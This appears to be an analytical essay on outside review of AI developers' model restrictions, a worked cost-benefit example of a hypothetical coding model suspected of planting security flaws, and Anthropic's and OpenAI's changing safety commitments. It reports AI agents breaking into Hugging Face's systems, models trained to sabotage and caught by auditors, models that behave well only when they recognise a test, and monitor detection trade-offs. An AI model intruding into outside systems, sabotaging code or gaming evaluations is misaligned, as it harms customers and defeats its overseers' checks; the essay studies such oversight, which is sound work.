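Even a reviewer on site can't see everything. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so refusing would at least embarrass OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its first assessment there is limited to one large training run.

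Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that Apollo has at OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that their team had skipped a planned test, Apollo might have to verify for itself that the test record was missing before it could publish this. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how that limits its conclusions.

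Outside reviewers' publication rights have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could still have vetoed that review because METR had agreed to do it under older terms. By contrast, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

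Anthropic did not use its veto over the Jurkovic review and made no redactions. It had no veto over METR's later assessment, but it redacted that one heavily. The main reason is probably that the Jurkovic review relied only on the risk report, while METR's assessment drew on extensive internal data. Reviewers with deeper access have more to report, including more that the developer may want to remove, so the right to publish becomes more important as access grows.

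Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This term suits partial restrictions poorly because a suspect model may be unreleased, as Astra was when OpenAI restricted it in August. The public would learn nothing about such a model from a review under the same terms. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

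### Auditors under the White House Accord and Illinois law

Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The Accord is voluntary, so an auditor's access and powers will depend on its contract with the company. OpenAI presents its four assessments as meeting its commitment. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, though he thinks the assessments fall short of Altman's separate promise. Companies may therefore be able to satisfy the Accord with quite limited reviews.

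Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Annual audits are too rare to supervise short restrictions, since a 30-day restriction has only about an 8% chance of being in force on the day an audit begins.

Annual auditors could be more useful for looking back. They could list every restriction from the past year and check whether the developer ran the promised tests, tightened the restriction when a trigger fired, and published its reasons for each renewal. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. That review deliberately excludes whether the resulting decisions were good. This keeps it manageable, but a company could pass by carefully following a weak procedure.

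### METR's check on Anthropic's August risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

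The public statement understated both the likely acceleration and the company's own doubts, though it wasn't clearly false, since 1.97 is less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

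This disagreement affects who gets to review the company. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. Its policy requires external review only if a risk report both covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed that threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. GovAI criticized such conditions as narrow when Anthropic introduced them. Under such conditions, a developer that judges its model to be just below the threshold can avoid compulsory review of that judgment. METR could check Anthropic's judgment only because Anthropic voluntarily allowed it to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust could also have demanded a review but had not done so for the August report.

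METR published a fuller study alongside its review. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was also very unsure of this.

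The range is so wide that METR's work doesn't prove that Anthropic had passed a factor of two, but it does make it hard to say confidently that it hadn't. A restriction that tightens "if tests show" a doubling would therefore have stayed as it was, while one that tightens "unless tests rule out" a doubling would have become stricter.

Outsiders can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and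 couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Readers can therefore tell that the public evidence is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's findings also came late. They appeared on November 5, which was 113 days after the July 15 cutoff for the models in the report. That delay may be acceptable for a broad study of a company's research, but a 30-day restriction could have ended and restarted three times over the same period.

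### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On August 26, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, published an independent investigation. Perez cites both the investigation and OpenAI's technical report, which came out the same day.

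The outsiders had at most about five weeks after the public disclosure, and they called their investigation "brief". They counted more than 70,000 messages between the agents, so they evidently had detailed internal records, presumably supplied by OpenAI. According to its title, the investigation covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, not whether OpenAI's managers had taken adequate precautions or which models should stay restricted.

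According to Perez, the two reports replaced an initial account in which a single system had strayed while pursuing its test objective. This is a strong reason not to settle a case on the developer's first explanation. It is less clear how much the outsiders contributed, since OpenAI's own report also corrected the account. Still, OpenAI probably had more reason to be thorough, knowing that outsiders would soon publish their own findings.

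The break-in was an unusually favorable case for an outside investigation. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. A developer that privately suspected a model would be under much less pressure to let outsiders investigate.

### Dependence, scarcity, secrecy and delay

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

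METR's refusal of payment only partly answers this, because METR still needs access, which a developer can withdraw. A better answer is that METR published an unwelcome finding about the August report. But the finding caused Anthropic only some embarrassment and didn't lose it a product, since METR agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether METR would be as firm if its verdict kept a profitable model restricted for another month. A fixed contract that the developer can't end early would help, as would rotating the staff who do the reviews.

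The shortage of reviewers makes dependence worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, and METR is part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs. If several developers restricted models in the same month, they might all want the same few people. GovAI replied that Anthropic could encourage new organizations by promising to work with them. Developers can also divide the work, as Anthropic's policy allows, so that a biologist and a security expert each review the part they understand. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed repeatable tests as well as expertise and access. A well-specified trigger makes review easier, because counting successful attacks takes far less skill than judging whether a model is safe.

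Secrecy is harder to deal with because developers have some good reasons for it. Details of a bypass could help attackers, and details of training could help rivals. But the reviewer can tell the public whether a trigger fired, which return conditions remain unmet, and whether redactions hide evidence that mattered to the reviewer's conclusions, all without revealing those details. The reviewer should have an unconditional right to publish these facts. The complete findings can go to the regulator, or at least to a board committee, as Transluce's will.

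A review can also delay the return of a safe model. If the restriction costs the developer $2 million a day, a 30-day review would cost it $60 million, even if the bug turned out to be harmless. The reviewers would probably spend most of that time arranging access and learning how the company works. An embedded reviewer has already done this and might need only a week to check a specific trigger or a sample of test results, which would cut the cost to $14 million. Checking while the investigation is still running would cut the cost further.

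A fast review is still inadequate if its scope is wrong. A reviewer who finishes in a week may have checked only the developer's arithmetic. If the developer suspects deception, the reviewer should have time to design new tests, even if that makes the review more expensive.

### Whether a reviewer can keep a restriction in place

None of the five arrangements clearly gives an external reviewer the power to keep a model restricted. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, and Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's board committee, but either company can restore access anyway. Auditors hired under the Accord will have no such power unless a company grants it. Illinois requires audits, but Perez finds that state AI laws in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system.

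Anthropic's policy allows the decision to come before the external review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then share it with the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board gets the report, though Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier. The Trust comes closer than any reviewer to having a veto, because both it and the board must approve a risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

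Advice can still change what a developer does. After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report's public version. But changing a report is easy compared with keeping a model off the market. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

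The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much difference an outside reviewer could make. In it, a restricted model had a 5.6% chance of being dangerous and returning to normal use because a completed test had missed the problem. If a reviewer catches half of these cases and can keep the restriction in place, the chance falls to 2.8%. If the developer overrules half of the reviewer's correct objections, it falls only to 4.2%. A reviewer who also objects to 5% of the safe models that pass their tests would wrongly delay a return 2.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05). These figures assume that the reviewer runs different tests from the developer, since repeating the same ones would mostly miss the same problems.

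A reviewer with this power might use it too freely, for the same reason that officials hesitate to lift restrictions. Gyges's worry about dependence would have the opposite effect, but it would be unwise to count on the two biases canceling out.

A narrower power would be enough. The developer could promise to loosen the restriction only after a named reviewer confirms in writing that the return conditions are met. The reviewer would have seven days to confirm this or name an unmet condition, and could not add new conditions. If the reviewer missed the deadline, or the developer disputed a refusal, a second reviewer named in advance would have seven more days to decide. The restriction would stay in place in the meantime. Anthropic or OpenAI could write this into a contract now, but if the developer could cancel the contract at will, it would still have the final decision.

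## A worked example of one suspect model over sixty days

Larch is an invented coding model that thousands of companies use to write and publish software. Its developer suspects that Larch sometimes plants security flaws in customers' code. Every figure about Larch and its developer is illustrative, and a real developer would have to estimate its own.

### How much one alarm shows

Before any alarm, the developer puts the chance of a serious fault at 5%. Its routine test catches 80% of faulty models and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones.

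Out of 1,000 models like Larch, 50 would be faulty, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 sound models. Since 40 of the 135 flagged models would be faulty, a flag raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 30%. A clean result would have lowered it to about 1.2%, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged models would be faulty.

After the alarm, the chance that Larch has a serious fault is 30%, six times what it was the day before. A developer that wants to dismiss the alarm can still truthfully say that it is probably false, because Larch is more likely to be sound than faulty.

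There is little evidence on whether real tests are this accurate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid the damning ones. Five models are too few to establish an error rate. An auditor who catches only 40% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time. The team also had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

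An 80% detection rate also depends on the fault showing up fairly often. If Larch planted a flaw in one task out of 1,000, a test would need about 1,600 tasks for an 80% chance of finding one. With 520 tasks, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, the chance would be about 41%.

### Partial restriction or full shutdown

The developer can cut Larch off from the internet and require a person to approve any code before publication. This partial restriction costs $2 million a day in lost business and removes 70% of the danger. A full shutdown costs $10 million a day and removes all of it.

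Let p be the chance that Larch is faulty, and D the expected harm per day, in millions of dollars, from a faulty model with no restrictions. The expected daily cost, counting both lost business and harm, is then:

- no restriction: pD
- partial restriction: 2 + 0.3pD
- full shutdown: 10

Shutdown is worth its extra $8 million when the 30% of danger that remains under a partial restriction costs more than that, or 0.3pD > 8. This requires D to exceed about $533 million a day at the original 5%, but only about $90 million after the alarm. By the same method, a partial restriction is better than no restriction when D exceeds $57 million before the alarm, or $9.6 million after it.

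Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test further between the two, and treat without more tests above the higher one. Larch's developer can combine testing with some treatment, because a partial restriction reduces the danger while the developer runs more tests.

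The rest of the example sets D at $40 million, which is what a 1% chance each month of a $120 billion disaster would average out to. With that figure, a partial restriction is the cheapest choice when the chance of a fault is between about 7% and 67%. The developer plans to run two new tests, each as accurate as the original but built differently, and can work out in advance what each result would mean:

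| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Chance of a fault | No restriction, per day | Partial restriction, per day | Full shutdown, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 5% | **$2.0 million** | $2.6 million | $10 million |
| After the alarm | 30% | $11.9 million | **$5.6 million** | $10 million |
| Alarm, then two clean tests | 2% | **$0.8 million** | $2.2 million | $10 million |
| Alarm, then one clean test and one alarm | 43% | $17.1 million | **$7.1 million** | $10 million |
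| Alarm, then two more alarms | 96% | $38.6 million | $13.6 million | **$10 million** |

One clean test would not be enough to lift the restriction, because it would leave the chance of a fault at 8.6%. A clean result only partly offsets an alarm on this test, since an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 8 (80% divided by 10%) and a clean result divides them by only 4.5 (90% divided by 20%).

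The two new tests have to be substantively different. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, more tests can't provide more information than that one strategy reveals.

### The timetable

The developer writes all these figures down before any alarm, along with the following dates:

| Day (illustrative) | What happens |
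|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm sounds. The partial restriction starts within hours, and the two new tests begin. |
| 10 | The investigators give the external reviewer an interim report. |
| 30 | Deadline. The restriction ends if the reviewer has confirmed two clean tests. If the case is unsettled, Larch shuts down unless the reviewer grants the one extension, of 15 days. |
| 45 | Larch shuts down automatically if the case is still unsettled. |
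| 60 | The developer publishes a review of the whole case. |

Starting the restriction within hours is realistic. When AI agents in a test attacked real people and organizations online, the UK government's AI Security Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. On a smaller scale, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

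By day 10 the investigators won't have finished the new tests, but they can search old records for signs of the fault. Anthropic ran such a search after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents showed that the scan worked. Larch's investigators could check their own search by planting a few flawed programs in the records. The interim report should also state how many test tasks the investigators have completed, so that the reviewer can press them early if they are behind.

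The test results are due on day 23, which leaves the reviewer a week to check them. If both are alarms, the developer shuts Larch down that day without waiting for the reviewer. (A real plan should also tighten the restriction during the extension, but the example leaves this out to keep the arithmetic simple.)

### If the model is cleared

Both tests are clean, which happens after about 58% of alarms. The reviewer confirms the results, and Larch returns to normal use on day 30. The restriction has cost the developer $60 million.

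Partially restricting Larch was a good decision on day 0, because nobody knew then whether it was sound, and thirty days of restriction could be expected to prevent about $249 million of harm (0.7 × 0.296 × $40 million × 30). If Larch was sound all along, the restriction prevented no harm, and the sales team will probably say that the money spent on the restriction was wasted.

There is still a 2% chance that Larch is faulty. That is lower than before the alarm, but one in 50 models cleared this way would have the fault, so the escalation trigger stays active after Larch returns.

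### If the fault is confirmed

In about 20% of cases, both tests give alarms and the developer shuts Larch down on day 23. If Larch has not been repaired by day 60, the developer will have lost $416 million, including $370 million from the shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. The developer should therefore use the first 23 days to help its most important customers prepare a substitute, even though they will probably never need it.

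A repaired Larch has to pass new tests rather than the old ones. If the investigators think there is an 80% chance that the repair worked, two clean results would lower the chance that the fault remains from 20% to about 1.2%, and Larch could return.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That was probably easier than withdrawing Larch would be, because no customers depended on the unreleased model.

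### If the result is inconclusive

About 22% of alarms lead to one clean test and one further alarm. The chance of a fault is then 43%, which is too high to lift the restriction and too low to justify a shutdown on cost alone. The reviewer sees that the investigators did the promised work and grants the extension, and the investigators use it to run two more tests.

The extension settles about three-quarters of these cases. Two clean results would lower the chance of a fault to 3.6%, and two alarms would raise it to 98%. Suppose the new tests disagree as well. The chance of a fault then rises to 57%, because an alarm is stronger evidence than a clean result. On day 45, Larch shuts down automatically. By day 60, the developer has spent $90 million on the partial restriction and $150 million on the shutdown.

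Only about 5% of alarms reach day 45 if the investigators do their work. A developer that often gets there either has poor tests or isn't trying very hard to finish its investigations.

### If a rival releases a comparable model on day 20

A rival can release a model during a restriction. Semafor reported that a new OpenAI model had a limited release on June 26, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

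Larch's customers can now switch to the rival's model, so suppose the partial restriction costs $4 million a day instead of $2 million. Keeping the restriction until day 30 costs an extra $20 million. Managers will also argue that restricting Larch no longer makes anyone safer, since people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

That argument has some merit for certain dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. If the worry were that criminals might use Larch to write malware, a rival's equally capable and less protected model could remove much of the benefit of restricting Larch. But Larch is suspected of planting flaws in customers' code. A rival's sound model doesn't protect customers who keep using Larch, though it makes a shutdown less disruptive for those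 who can switch.

The plan would not need to change even if the argument were half right. Suppose the rival's release halves the harm that the developer could prevent, to $20 million a day, and doubles the cost of the restriction. With a 30% chance of a fault, the partial restriction would cost $5.8 million a day and no restriction would cost $5.9 million. The two costs are nearly equal, and the test results are only three days away.

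The timetable therefore has no competitor clause. Stelling and colleagues criticized OpenAI's framework on similar grounds, because its argument about added risk made how much danger OpenAI would accept depend on other companies. A rival's release can even increase the danger. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which people use a leaked model to find ways past another company's filters, and that company has to shut down its own model.

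### The figures that matter most

The table changes one figure at a time and recalculates the harm at which shutdown becomes the better choice on day 0:

| Change (all figures illustrative) | Chance of a fault after the alarm | Shut down if daily harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $90 million |
| Chance before the alarm is 1%, not 5% | 7% | $357 million |
| Chance before the alarm is 10% | 47% | $57 million |
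| False alarms in 2% of sound models, not 10% | 68% | $39 million |
| False alarms in 30% | 12% | $217 million |
| Test catches 50% of faults, not 80% | 21% | $128 million |
| Partial restriction removes 50% of the danger, not 70% | 30% | $54 million |
| Partial restriction removes 90% | 30% | $270 million |
| Shutdown costs $50 million a day, not $10 million | 30% | $540 million |

The daily harm, D, is the hardest figure to estimate and probably the most important. At the same 1% monthly risk, someone should shut Larch down on day 0 if they expect a $400 billion disaster, but leave it alone if they expect a $20 billion one. After the alarm, a partial restriction is best for any D between $9.6 million and $90 million a day, so the developer can misestimate D by quite a lot without choosing badly.

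Lowering a test's false-alarm rate makes its alarms much more credible, but it also makes the test miss more real problems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), one combination of detectors caught 56% of misaligned outputs when it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable ones, but only 35% when false alarms were limited to 0.5%. These figures are for single outputs, not whole models, but a test like Larch's involves the same trade-off.

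Changing the detection rate affects the alarm less than it affects the decision to lift the restriction. If each test caught only 50% of faults, two clean results would leave a 7.5% chance of a fault, slightly too high for Larch to return.

The 70% is mostly guesswork. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get past cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a cut of about 79%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time with Astra, compared with over 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For that attacker, the better safeguards remove only about 41% of the danger. Larch's restriction would also remove less danger if the model disguised the flaws in its code, because the people approving the code would miss more of them.

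The cost of a shutdown could be far higher for a leading company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so $10 million is only about 5% of the company's daily revenue. Some customers would switch to Anthropic's other models, which would limit the loss, but the damage can outlast the shutdown. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that government actions like the one in June could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

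### The step a firm would most want to change

The developer would be most tempted to change the automatic shutdown on day 45. Its daily costs then jump from $2 million to $10 million, although nobody has proved that Larch is faulty. Another 15 days of partial restriction would save it $120 million. The extra expected harm would be about $103 million, but much of that would fall on other people. If the developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits for example, the delay would leave it about $94 million better off.

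The developer could also reasonably argue against the shutdown. Even counting the harm to everyone, the shutdown costs about $17 million more over those 15 days than it saves. At a 57% chance of a fault, a partial restriction is still slightly cheaper.

The reason to keep the shutdown is its effect before day 45. Without it, the developer could save money by never finishing the investigation, as the earlier stalling calculation showed using the same costs. Only about 5% of alarms should reach day 45, so the rule's expected cost is about $0.9 million per alarm. Settling a case one day sooner is worth about $1.5 million on average, because sound models return earlier and faulty ones shut down earlier. So if the threat of a shutdown speeds up the typical investigation by even a day, the rule saves more than it costs. The developer can see this on day 0, but by day 45 the threat has had its effect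 and only the cost of the shutdown remains.

A developer could also escape the plan less visibly, by changing the figures instead of the dates. If it decided after the alarm that the original chance of a fault had been 0.9%, not 5%, the alarm would raise that chance to only 6.8%, just below the level that justifies a restriction. Nobody could easily prove that 0.9% was wrong, so the developer has to record its figures before the alarm, and the review on day 60 should publish them beside the results. Over many cases, the reviews would also show whether the figures were accurate. About six of every 20 alarms should turn out to be real. If only one does, the developer has probably overestimated either the accuracy of its test or the original chance of a fault.

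## What developers have done when safety commitments became costly

Larch's developer could save about $94 million by postponing a shutdown it had promised. That figure excludes the effect of competitors, and real developers have several. The record of how real developers have handled costly promises is short and mostly dates from 2026. It includes one large retreat from a commitment, hundreds of smaller changes to published policies, and a few occasions when a company held back a model or a training run.

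### Why competition might defeat a promise

A developer that restricts its model when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, and if a rival's model is just as dangerous, the public is hardly any safer. The developer may also fall behind and lose its influence over the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes this argument about pausing development. If one company stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

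Suppose two developers discover that criminals are misusing their equally capable models. Restricting a model for a month costs its developer $20 million in sales. If only one developer does it, another $40 million of its business moves to the rival, and the criminals move too. If both do it, the misuse stops, which is worth $50 million to each through fewer lawsuits and a lower risk of harsh new laws. The developer's gain or loss is then:

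| Hypothetical figures | Rival restricts | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | +$30 million | −$60 million |
| Developer doesn't | +$40 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer makes more money by not restricting its model. The rival has the same incentive, so neither restricts its model, although both would be $30 million better off if they both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

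People who think developers can keep such promises usually reply that delays can be short, that trust has commercial value, and that rivals may follow. All three would change the figures. If customers and recruits reward a careful developer with $15 million of extra business, restricting the model earns $45 million when the rival does the same, more than the $40 million the developer would earn by not restricting. But it loses $45 million if the rival doesn't follow. If r is the chance that the rival follows, the developer should restrict the model only when 45r − 45(1 − r) > 40r, which requires r to be above 90%. A brief restriction is much easier to justify. If it costs only $12 million in total and brings in the same $15 million of extra business, the developer gains $3 million even if the rival doesn't follow.

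There is some evidence that rivals follow when one company adopts a safety policy. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks people who accept a job there to tell the companies they turned down which good practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in believing this. Publishing a policy is also much cheaper than restricting a product that customers are paying for.

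Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety.

That objection matters because arguments against stopping unilaterally usually assume that staying in the race does no harm. Roger Dearnaley works through a numerical example in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it first, and a 60% chance otherwise. If the careful company stays in the race and wins with probability p, the overall chance is 0.6 + 0.2p, which exceeds 60% for any p above zero. But suppose its presence makes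 everyone hurry, lowering both chances by ten percentage points. The overall chance is then 0.5 + 0.2p, so staying in the race helps only if the company has more than a 50% chance of winning.

The competitive argument is also weaker when a model endangers its own customers, as Larch might, because restricting it protects them whatever rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment until they were.

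The company replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. The main changes, drawn from the new policy and from GovAI's comparison of the two, were:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Pause | No general promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
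| Security against theft of the model by governments | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | A written case that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals that aren't binding |

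Anthropic gave up promises about what it would do once models became more dangerous and safeguards more expensive, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The promise about AI researchers may have been close to taking effect. On February 10, Anthropic warned that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic had other reasons for a rewrite this large, and its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis. But outsiders waiting for the written case no longer had a promise that they would get it.

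### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason was the competitive argument. It added that its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the promise because it expected a competitive disadvantage, before competition had forced it to decide whether to keep it. Changing the promise early was more honest than backing out when a pause was due, but it also means that nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept its word.

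Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the biological risk was either low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. In these cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It complained that uncertain results did little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

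Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards is less convincing. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments is not currently possible. That is a good reason not to promise such security by a certain date. But the old policy promised a pause if the safeguards weren't ready, so the pause was meant for cases where they proved difficult to build.

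A further reason, GovAI reports, is that a company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong incentive not to declare it. Strict deadlines create a similar problem. By removing the pause requirement, Anthropic may have made it easier for its staff to say openly that a model is dangerous. The new policy commits the company to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

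Some of this was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that it probably couldn't build the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. By 2026 it had learned mostly that governments had not stepped in. The change was therefore partly a response to new information and partly a case of time inconsistency.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

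Anthropic's old promise had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading toward an imminent global catastrophe. The much broader October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

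Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says so in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise seem firmer than it was. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and reports that some people lost trust in the company's other commitments as a result. GovAI was less troubled than many because it had already thought a pause unlikely. It concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor.

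The charge of a broken promise is therefore weak if it means that Anthropic violated its policy, because the company changed the text openly, by a procedure the text allowed. A stronger form of the charge is that people relied on the promise. Employees, customers and legislators had reason to think that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make a model safe, and few of them would have read the footnote. A promise gives them little protection if its maker can rewrite it whenever keeping it looks too burdensome.

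GovAI notes that the old promise also made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A company that reports high risk but carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### What the competitor clauses require

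Appendix A of Anthropic's policy now contains three commitments that depend on its rivals. Two are the promises to delay described earlier, which apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its comparable rivals have strong safety measures. The third applies if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

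These commitments apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every rival with one has strong safety measures. Suppose there are four such rivals, with an independent 70% chance of good evidence for each. The chance of having it for all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If even one of them is too secretive to provide that evidence, the commitments don't apply. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

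Anthropic's duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the duty expires within about three months, whether or not Anthropic has fixed the problem. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework keeps safeguards in place by default but says the company may lower them if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

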